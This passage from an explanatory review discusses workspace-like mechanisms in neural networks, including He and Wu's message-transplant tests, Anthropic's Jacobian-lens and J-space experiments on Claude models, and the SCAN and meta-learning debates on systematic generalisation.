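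Other gains were smaller. In a test of tracking an object in a video, even when other objects covered it, a transformer with a workspace chose the right one of 36 locations 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary transformer. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On Atari games, Goyal and colleagues trained recurrent independent mechanisms on one game and then on another, for 36 pairs of games. Adding a workspace raised the median score by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second. Of these tests, this one is the closest to testing generalisation, since it measures how well knowledge survives a change of task.

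Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a design, tested networks on questions about coloured shapes. Networks learned much more slowly when the researchers reset the workspace at every layer, so keeping information from one layer to the next mattered. Replacing the workspace with a second round of direct attention also made results significantly worse. A second round lets information pass through an intermediate module, as a workspace does, but it doesn't force all messages through one channel. The comparison is therefore evidence that a shared channel helps, although it doesn't show what the modules do with the messages.

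### Testing what the workspace computes

In workspace theory, the modules that receive a broadcast must use it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, show that correct answers don't prove that they do. Suppose one module knows who holds each object, a second knows where each person is, and the network has to answer "Where is the football?" The first module could send the holder's name, and the second could look up that person's location in its own memory. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is the process the theory describes. But if the first module also has access to the locations, it could send the finished answer for the second to pass on, which they call relay. In both cases, the network answers correctly when the channel is intact and fails when the researchers cut it.

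To separate the possibilities, they replace the first module's message with the one it wrote for a different input. In the original input, Jeff is holding the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the second, it is Bill who holds the football, and he is in the kitchen. Asked where the football is, a network that ignores the transplanted message will still answer "room", and one that relays it will answer "kitchen". One that combines the message with the original input will take the name Bill from the message, look him up in the original input, and answer "hospital", which is correct for neither input.

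He and Wu first tried the test on small networks they had designed either to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to a language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules can communicate only through a learned workspace. Four versions of this model answered 98% of new two-step questions correctly. The share of "hospital" answers rose from 0.4% before the transplant to 97.2% after it.

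The message worked by changing what the second module looked up. When He and Wu kept the transplanted message but restored that module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they restored the original message and changed only the queries, the "hospital" answer appeared just as reliably. In a variant with three receiving modules, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights, one transplanted message made all three give their own correct combination 84% of the time, against 3% without it. This is direct evidence of broadcast because one message served several different uses.

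Other networks with a workspace did not use it this way.

| Model | Effect of switching off the workspace | Answers after the transplant | What the modules do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four main models | Accuracy on two-step questions fell by 69 to 78 points | 97.2% "hospital" | Recombine |
| Model trained with unreliable location records in the second module | The model failed | "Kitchen" in 511 of 512 cases | Relay |
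| The same model with reliable records | The model failed | "Hospital" in all 512 cases | Recombine |
| Model in which one module reads all the records | 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still right | No change in any of 2,048 cases | Ignore the workspace |

The two models in the middle rows had the same design and differed only in their training data. In the relaying model, the researchers scrambled the second module's location records during training, so only the first module could work out the answer. The two models did not differ in accuracy or in the effect of cutting the channel. In the last model, one module could find both facts by itself, so training did not favor using the broadcast.

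Competition for the workspace was not necessary either, since models that always gave every module an equal share used the broadcast in the same way as models that learned how to divide it. For the few-principles hypothesis, this separates the shared channel from the competition for it, which workspace theory combines. A shared channel may help a learner even if competition adds little.

These experiments used tiny invented worlds with four people, four objects and four places, though the main models still recombined in 95% of cases when the worlds were twice as large. He and Wu also tested a workspace with slots, like Goyal and colleagues', and found the same signs of recombination, which suggests that this slotted design can work as intended. Whether it does in a particular trained network depends on what each module knows and on the training data. Engineers who build in a workspace therefore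 have to check how the network uses it, just as they have to check whether built-in modules specialise.

The test can also be used on models without a designed workspace. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer, He and Wu replaced the internal representation of a name that the model would later look up in a table of codes. The number of answers that combined the new name with the original table rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. He and Wu propose next applying the test to the J-space, the workspace-like representations that researchers have found in large language models.

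## A workspace that appeared in a language model without being designed

When He and Wu tested networks with a workspace, the workspace was part of the design. An ordinary transformer is not designed with one. At each position in the text, all its layers read from and add to the same long list of numbers, the residual stream, and no part of that list is reserved for a few important contents. If training nevertheless produces a small set of representations that the rest of the network uses for many purposes, the network has developed something like the human workspace without engineers copying it.

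In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presented evidence of such a workspace in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). They started from five properties of the contents of human awareness. People can report these contents, bring them to mind on purpose, reason with them step by step and use them for whatever task comes up, while routine processing goes on without them. The researchers searched a model for representations it could report, then tested whether the same ones had the other four properties. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

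### Reading activations as words

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. A small change to it shifts the numbers in the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*th number in the final layer per unit of change in the *j*th number in the activation.

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes what a concept generally does with what it does in that prompt. Take "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Pushing an activation towards "spider" makes "8" more likely here, but not in most other texts. Over many texts, the effect that persists is that the word "spider" itself becomes more likely, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages, over every starting position *t*, and over every position *t′*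 from there on:

$$J_\ell=\underset{p,\;t\le t'}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial\,h_{L}(t')}{\partial\,h_{\ell}(t)}$$

Here *h<sub>ℓ</sub>*(*t*) is the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t* of a passage *p*, and *L* is the final layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average, normalise the result, and apply *W<sub>U</sub>*, the model's own table for turning a final activation into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word):

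$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

This is the Jacobian lens, which ranks every token by how strongly the activation tends to make the model produce it. On the prompt about webs, "spider" ranks near the top in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* and so assumes that every layer encodes information the same way as the last one. It finds many of the same words in later layers but mostly fragments in earlier ones.

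Each row of *W<sub>U</sub>J<sub>ℓ</sub>* is a direction *v<sub>i</sub>* that belongs to one token. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a combination of enough directions could reproduce any activation at all. The J-space contains only the combinations that use a few directions, with no negative amounts:

$$h_J=\sum_{i\in S}a_i v_i,\qquad a_i\ge 0,\quad |S|\le k$$

The researchers usually set *k* to 25 or less. Suppose an activation had two numbers and there were three tokens, whose directions pointed at 0°, 120° and 240° on a plane. The J-space would cover the whole plane with *k* = 2, but only three rays with *k* = 1. In the *k* = 1 case, an activation 10° away from a ray would be almost inside the J-space, because the nearest point on the ray accounts for 97% of its squared length. For an activation 60° away from the nearest ray, the figure is 25%. In the Claude models,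 the J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about 10% of the variation.

To test whether these directions matter, the researchers measure how much of an activation lies along "spider" and how much along "ant", then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Is the J-space special?

The lens selects directions by their effect on later words, which almost guarantees the first property. A fairer test compares the J-space with the rest of the network's representation of the same concept. The researchers built concept representations without the lens by taking the average activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each representation into its J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder.

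The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another at every position in the text, using the same strength for every version of the swap. A second test used questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about webs. For these, they built the representation of the middle step from other prompts that implied it.

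| Test | Swapping lens directions | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the remainder | Swapping the remainder with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New item among the five likeliest answers | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step answer changes to match the swap | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column matters because a change outside the J-space can cause later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers blocked that route by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, changing the remainder had almost no effect, although the remainder holds most of the variation.

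### Control, reasoning and reuse

To test deliberate control, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens across a range of layers was "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" through later layers. None of these words appeared in the copied text.

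Much of this effect is probably not control. Mentioning the fruit or the sum in the prompt put it into the J-space nearly as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about something had little more effect than mentioning it, and people have similar trouble with such instructions. A milder instruction gives better evidence of control. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task reduced its presence well below the level after a mention. The researchers also told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens, while a separate measure of the code's language, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. Real Python code changed that measure strongly.

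In the tests of reasoning, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 such questions, swapping the middle step produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier than swaps of the answer itself, by about 17% of the model's depth, which is evidence against the "spider" direction simply containing some "8". When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers.

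To test flexible use, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in the same way in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This resembles the recombination that He and Wu tested for, because the answer depends on both the swapped-in country and the original question. But the swap was less reliable across 16 kinds of question, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a number may not match the direction for the number's name.

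### Swapping Spanish for French

The selectivity test used passages that never named the language they were written in. One was in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
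| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held over eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all the tasks, so its presence alone did not determine whether the model used it. The Spanish words stayed in the input and gave the model plenty of evidence about how to carry on, so continuing the text doesn't depend on the nameable concept "Spanish". The experiment does not establish that the model has two separate systems for language.

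A second experiment used the number of characters in a line, which a language model has to track to break lines at the right width but which normally stays out of the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The model had the character count in every case, but the count entered the J-space only when the task required the model to name it or work with it.

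### Removing the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was already likely to produce next, so that the removal would disrupt its internal steps and not its ability to state an answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model's predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

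Of fourteen tasks, some held up even under the heaviest removal, including multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, and finding an answer in a passage. On others, including analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets, performance fell below that of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because written intermediate results don't need to be held in the J-space.

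Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as closer to what people do automatically, but acknowledge the match is imperfect. They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that is independent of the J-space, which would make selectivity true by definition. The Spanish passages and the line lengths are therefore better evidence than the fourteen tasks, because in those cases the same information was used both routinely and flexibly.

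### Depth, sharpness and capacity

The J-space behaves like a workspace only in part of the model. In the first third of the layers, the lens mostly shows noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it shows abstract words that persist over several positions, and after that it shows the next word.

The researchers tested for ignition by replacing a word's initial representation with a mixture of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit …". In the early layers, activations changed in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, they were close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold in the mixture. With the most ambiguous mixtures, individual trials fell into two groups with few in between, as human ratings of briefly flashed digits do.

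This measure of sharpness did not use the lens, so the change in behaviour at that depth is not an artefact of the lens. But activity outside the J-space also split into two groups, though somewhat later, so sharp switching is not unique to the J-space. It could be common in networks that have to turn uncertain input into a definite word.

About 25 lens directions were active at a time in a typical middle layer, though several can belong to one idea. For example, after the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers measured capacity by giving the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those already read at any point across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, the lens showed nearly the whole list after the first few words, including words the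 model had not yet read, so it was showing the category and not a memory of the items. When the category changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

Some contents of the workspace also competed with each other. When the researchers asked the model to concentrate on two concepts while it copied a sentence, both appeared at the same position about as often as chance would predict. When they asked it to concentrate on a concept and the answer to a sum, the two shared a position much less often than chance (9%, against an expected 29%). The correct answer reached the top few words in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only extra task. Nobody built this limit into the network. That favours the account of Musslick, Frankland and Cohen, in which sharing representations across tasks causes the limit, over the idea that a learner needs a built-in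 limit to develop a shared code.

The weights also provide evidence of broadcast. In the middle layers, the next layer's small network amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. One per cent of the attention heads in these layers specialised in copying J-space content to later positions. When the researchers disabled those heads, the rate at which the model named a concept they had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not lower this rate.

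### Before and after training as an assistant

Training on text prediction alone produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space was already present and played a causal role in the base model, so training on text prediction was enough to produce it.

Post-training changed what the J-space contained. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of a painkiller, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain had gone. While processing this sentence, the post-trained model had "unsafe" and "dangerous" in its J-space, whereas the base model had "pain" and "now". Both gave similar answers. In another experiment, the models had to copy a sentence without thinking about some concept, but the concept appeared in both models' J-spaces anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and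 17% of the base model's. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a trace of self-monitoring, but the words may have been a response to the instruction rather than the failure.

### What the theory's founders make of it

In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark. They point out that the contents of the J-space, like those of the human workspace, are reportable, make up a small part of what the system represents, and influence many other processes. In both cases, deliberate reasoning depends on these contents but routine processing does not.

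Dehaene and Naccache also describe large differences. Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, whereas a transformer processes each position in a single pass from first layer to last. They acknowledge that a long stack of layers may partly substitute for loops, and that the model can build on its own earlier output. A transformer's attention can also retrieve anything from earlier in the text, so the J-space, unlike human working memory, does not have to maintain information. The J-space is a set of directions across ordinary units, while the theory predicts that the brain has specialised neurons with long fibres. However, some recordings from monkeys suggest that brains may also use overlapping codes.

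Dehaene and Naccache regard ignition as only partly shown. Their first draft asked for a test with stimuli near the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues then added the experiment with blended countries. The capacity of 25 active tokens also looked too high to them, since most estimates for people are three or four items. The list experiments then reduced it to one or two coherent ideas per layer, but Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

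Their suggestions led to another experiment, based on a test of conscious control in people. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. The model was told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. Removing the direction from the late part made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Because the researchers had not designed the lens to find this difference, it is a stronger parallel with people than reportability, which the lens selects for.

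People also seem to need conscious access to link two events across a gap. To test this in a model, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed word lists in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

The commentators helped build the theory and exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team, so their commentary is informed but not independent. Their conclusion also suits the theory. They suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible processing, one that brains and machines both reach when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results.

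### Tests on open models

A test of that suggestion has to include models from other developers. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026), from August, looks for ignition in twelve openly available models. The method corrupts a varying share of the input words, then trains a simple classifier at each layer to recover some fact about the sentence, such as whether it is grammatical. Accuracy usually rises with depth, and the index is the steepness *β* of an S-shaped curve through the results:

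$$f(\ell)=y_{\min}+\frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

Here *ℓ* is the layer, *ℓ*<sub>0</sub> is the layer at the middle of the rise, and *y*<sub>min</sub> and *y*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest accuracy. The average steepness was 130.0 for nine ordinary transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models, which carry information along the text without attention. Rahbar takes this difference as a sign that attention provides the broadcast that ignition needs.

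These numbers deserve little weight. By this formula, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of its rise within 4.39/*β* layers, which is 0.03 of a layer for the transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. No network has fractions of a layer, so the averages probably reflect how often a curve looked like a step, not how sharp each rise was. Almost a quarter of the fits reached 300, the maximum Rahbar allowed. The gap between the transformers and Mamba remained after excluding those fits, but the smaller Mamba model scored higher than two of the transformers.

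Three of the four predictions Rahbar made in advance did not hold. Neither larger models nor clearer input consistently produced sharper transitions. A model that runs the same layers repeatedly, and so comes closest to the brain's loops, scored below the average transformer across its depth. It scored higher across its repetitions, but Rahbar took that measurement only after seeing the first result. The index measures how quickly information becomes readable from layer to layer, while ignition in people concerns how the response changes as the stimulus gets stronger. Gurnee and colleagues' test with blended countries is closer to the human experiment.

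The lens is easier to reproduce. Anthropic released its code, and the website Neuronpedia has published lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies one to Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The test used one prompt and did not swap the concept for another, so it reproduces the readout but not the evidence that the model uses the concept. He and Wu's experiment with the open model Qwen, in which a transplanted name combined with the original table, is closer to a causal replication, although they did not use the lens.

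According to the article, the evidence is too weak to conclude that evolution and gradient descent found the same solution. The article proposes the more modest conclusion that a shared format may be useful to any learner that has to keep intermediate results for later uses it can't predict.

### Three ways to read the result

The workspace might be partly a product of the lens. The lens can only find content that tends to become words, and nearly all the tests score words. If the model represented the layout of a room in a form that many processes used but no word captured, the lens would miss it. It also misses ordinary concepts whose names take several tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears only as "phot". The evidence from the weights may be somewhat circular, because the lens averages effects that pass through the next layer and so favours directions that the next layer amplifies.

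But the definition of the lens does not explain why exchanging "spider" for "ant" should produce 6, or why removing "France" should affect avoiding a word more than naming it. It also doesn't explain why, in experiments with concept representations built without the lens, a small J-space part accounted for most of the effect. The lens probably affects where the workspace's boundaries appear to be more than whether it appears to act as a workspace. To check this directly, researchers could look for the directions that the most later components depend on, ignoring words, and then test whether the model can name what they represent. If it often cannot, the shared format is broader than the J-space and only looked verbal because of the method.

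Another possibility is that the model acquired the arrangement from its training text. People wrote that text, and according to workspace theory, everything they reported in it had passed through their own workspaces. The text therefore consists of nameable concepts, mostly a few at a time, with reasoning set out in steps. A network that learns to predict such text might organise its own processing the same way. This explanation fits the presence of the J-space in the base model and a result with Haiku 4.5. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 only to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. Afterwards, words such as "honestly" appeared in its J-space during uninterrupted tasks, and its behaviour changed. Training a model on what to say can therefore change what its J-space holds, but this does not show that text creates the J-space.

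If a workspace is instead a general solution, it should appear wherever a learner has to pass intermediate results to operations it cannot foresee. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument, that the features theories of consciousness look for overlap closely with those general intelligence needs. Chandaria and colleagues describe this part of their report as speculative and contested. Workspace theorists also report ignition in animals, so brains do not need text to develop it. This does not settle where the J-space came from, because all the Claude models in the study learned from human text.

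Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training an ordinary transformer on material that nobody wrote, such as randomly generated games or invented worlds like He and Wu's. Some tasks would require the network to reuse intermediate results in varied ways, and others would not. If a narrow set of widely used representations appeared only with the first kind of task, that would support a general principle. If it appeared only after training on human text, inheritance would be the better explanation. A network trained without human text has no words, so the lens would have to measure influence on its moves or other outputs.

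Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the J-space is verbal because a language model only produces tokens, and they predict that a model that also generates images could develop a visual part of its workspace. A transformer's layers already share one stream, which may make a common format easy to learn. Finding the same organisation in networks without that stream would therefore be stronger evidence for a principle that does not depend on the architecture.

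## Whether recombination must be built in or can be learned from data

Goyal and Bengio proposed their biases mainly to give networks systematic generalisation. If networks can learn this ability through training alone, engineers have less reason to build the biases in. Similarly, they have less reason to design a workspace if one arises from learning to predict text. The dispute over whether ordinary networks can recombine what they know is older than deep learning.

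### A challenge from 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were not plausible models of the mind. They pointed out that mental abilities come in related groups. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and nobody learns their first language one sentence at a time, as a tourist might from a phrasebook. The link between the two abilities follows if the mind builds thoughts by applying general rules to symbols, because the two sentences use the same symbols and the same rule.

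Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could wire up a network that handled both sentences. But someone could just as easily wire up a network that handled only one, so the theory that minds are networks doesn't explain why nobody understands one sentence without understanding the other. They also argued that if a network came to work with symbols and rules, the symbols and rules would explain the behaviour, and the network would only implement them.

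### Commands with an unfamiliar verb

The test known as SCAN turns this argument into an experiment. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, wrote a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, using 13 words, for a network to translate into sequences of six possible actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over:

RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

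Other words repeat an action or join two commands. Each command has exactly one correct translation. Csordás and colleagues later used the same toy language to look for reusable parts inside networks.

Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
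| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| All except those that combine "turn left" with other words | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All except those that combine "jump" with other words | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The first result shows that the networks could translate new commands. Even a network trained on 4% of the commands, about 840, translated around 93% of the others. But the parts of a random test command had usually appeared in similar combinations during training. For the result in the last row, the network had seen "jump" only by itself. It had seen "run twice" and "walk twice" but could not translate "jump twice".

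The networks did much better with "turn left" because the action LTURN also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left". Even on these commands, one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake that is hard to imagine in someone who understands the first command. Adding examples of "jump" in combination helped gradually, whereas a learner that had found the rule would have needed none. The network got 38% of the remaining combinations right with 8 such examples, 78% with 16, and 88% with 32.

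However, the training data do not strictly require the right answer, because nothing in them implies that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the networks may have lacked evidence for this. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The failure is perhaps best described as the lack of an inductive bias that people have, which is to assume that a new verb will behave like the verbs they know.

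One response was to build the preference into the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network with separate parts for what words mean and how they combine, which did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Convolutional networks also improved on recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors were still unsystematic, so they had not fully learned any of the rules. Lake and Baroni had suggested adding structure, but also suggested keeping the same network and changing what it trains on.

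### Training on a new language every time

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried the second suggestion and compared the result with people. The 25 participants learned an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" produces the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" alternates its two neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

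Participants saw 14 examples and then had to translate 10 new phrases, some of which combined the operations. For example, "wif blicket dax kiki lug" translates to blue, green, red, green. Participants chose from six colours, so a random guess at a two-colour answer would be right 1 time in 36.

The network was a small standard transformer with 1.4 million parameters. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language, so "dax" could be a colour in one episode and an operation in the next. In each episode, the network received the study examples and a new phrase together as its input and had to translate the phrase. Storing the meaning of "dax" in its weights would not have helped, since the next episode changed it, but the way to work out meanings from examples and combine them stayed the same. Training over many tasks so that the learner gets better at picking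 up new ones is called meta-learning. The researchers froze the weights during the test, so the network had to learn the language in context, from the study examples.

| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translations | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct translations longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
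| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers sampled in proportion to the probabilities the network assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer instead, every translation was correct.

The similar errors are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the network to make them. In some training episodes, they replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake, about as often as people made such mistakes. A version trained only on correct answers predicted the human responses less well. A hand-written symbolic model, which combined the true grammar with occasional human-like mistakes, predicted them about as well as the network did. On this task, the human data do not favour a network over a set of rules.

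A second task did distinguish the two models. Another 29 people saw no examples and had to guess translations for seven unfamiliar phrases. Seventeen of them gave each word one colour, kept the colours in word order and gave different phrases different translations. The others were less regular. A network trained on some participants' answers predicted the rest better than the symbolic model, which had these three tendencies built in but could not learn anything else from the data. The finding fits the long-standing argument by critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn that human thought is less rule-like than the two assumed.

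The same method nearly solved parts of SCAN. When Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of words from one episode to the next, the error rate on combinations with "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. The transformer's architecture was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the training tasks. But the swapping supplied an assumption that the earlier networks had lacked, namely that words can exchange roles.

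The method had a 100% error rate on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training. It also failed on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test in which a network turns English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the questions in that episode do not resemble its study examples.

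Fodor and Pylyshyn might reply that training had just made the network carry out symbolic rules. The study measured only behaviour, so it cannot settle that. But it does counter the objection that systematicity in a network would be an accident, since a network that has to learn a new language in every episode can hardly succeed without it. Russin, McGrath and colleagues suggest that this may be an original solution to the old puzzle. Human systematicity may also depend on practice, since children are not born able to combine operations as adults do. Lake and Baroni don't think children practise on thousands of artificial grammars, but they find it plausible that incentive and practice sharpen the skill.

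### Evolution as an outer loop

Meta-learning has two loops. In the inner loop, the learner picks up one new language from examples. In the outer loop, gradient descent changes the learner so that it learns the next language better. Evolution can be described in the same way, with an animal's learning during its life as the inner loop and natural selection over generations as the outer one. Goyal and Bengio similarly credit evolution, competition and changing environments with pushing animals to adapt quickly.

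What an outer loop leaves behind is a prior. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes a formal connection between meta-learning and Bayesian inference. Suppose the outer loop draws each task *T* with probability *p*(*T*) and penalises the learner for poor predictions. After seeing examples *D*, the best possible prediction of the answer *y* to a question *x* is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T p(y\mid x,T)\,p(T\mid D),\qquad p(T\mid D)\propto p(D\mid T)\,p(T)$$

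This is a weighted average of hypotheses, like the prediction of Solomonoff's ideal learner, except that a hypothesis's starting weight depends on its frequency in the outer loop instead of the length of its program. Suppose that a new word combines like a verb in nine out of ten episodes, and in the tenth it is a fixed exclamation that combines with nothing. If a learner has seen the word only by itself, its evidence fits both cases equally well, so it should expect the word to combine with a probability of 0.9. A network trained once on SCAN has no earlier episodes from which to learn these weights.

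From this angle, whether something is "built in" or "learned" depends on which loop one means. A newborn's preferences are built into the child, but its ancestors acquired them from experience. The comparison is limited because selection can only strengthen a bias that the starting population already has, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed with imaginary creatures. Lake and Baroni's outer loop started with a transformer, whose attention operation moves information between positions regardless of what the words are. They count attention among the innovations Fodor and Pylyshyn did not foresee.

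Evolution can also pass on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of at most two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot list them individually and has to give general instructions for growing and adjusting a brain. This gives some support to the idea that a few principles could explain cognition, although a gigabyte also has room for many special-purpose circuits. Training a language model does the work of both evolution and individual learning, so the amount of text it needs can't be compared directly with a child's experience.

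### Fast and slow learning in one network

Lake and Baroni's network could not change its weights during the test, but people also learn slowly, by practice. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) studied networks that can learn both in context and by changing their weights. The paper is the published version of *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, the rival account of why people benefit from practising one task at a time.

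The two kinds of learning compete because gradient descent changes weights in proportion to the remaining error. If a network can work out the answers from the examples in its input, it makes few errors, so its weights hardly change.

The first experiment used items that varied in two features, such as the length and angle of a line. In the rule version, one feature determined an item's category. In the other version, the researchers rotated the category boundary by 45 degrees, so both features mattered and no short rule worked. In an earlier study, people learned the rule version better when items were grouped by category (effect size 0.47) and the rotated version better when the categories were mixed (0.33).

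An untrained transformer that learned only through its weights did better with mixed items in both versions, because it forgot the first category while learning the second. Russin and colleagues then meta-trained a network on many rule-based tasks in which the categories came one after the other. With its weights frozen, this network could solve new rule-based tasks from the examples in its input, and did so better when each category's items came together, but it struggled with the rotated version. When the researchers let its weights change as well, the network reproduced the whole human pattern. In-context learning handled the rule version, while its errors on the rotated version led to weight changes, and learning through weights works better with mixed items.

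In a second task, the learner places coloured animals on a grid, where the colour determines one coordinate and the animal the other. After seeing 9 of the 25 combinations, a learner who understands the rule can place the other 16. In the human study, 47 of 58 people (81%) managed this when the examples came in organised blocks, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) when they came in mixed order. Networks that learned only through their weights memorised the examples and did badly on new combinations. Meta-trained networks placed the new combinations well and, like people, did better with blocks.

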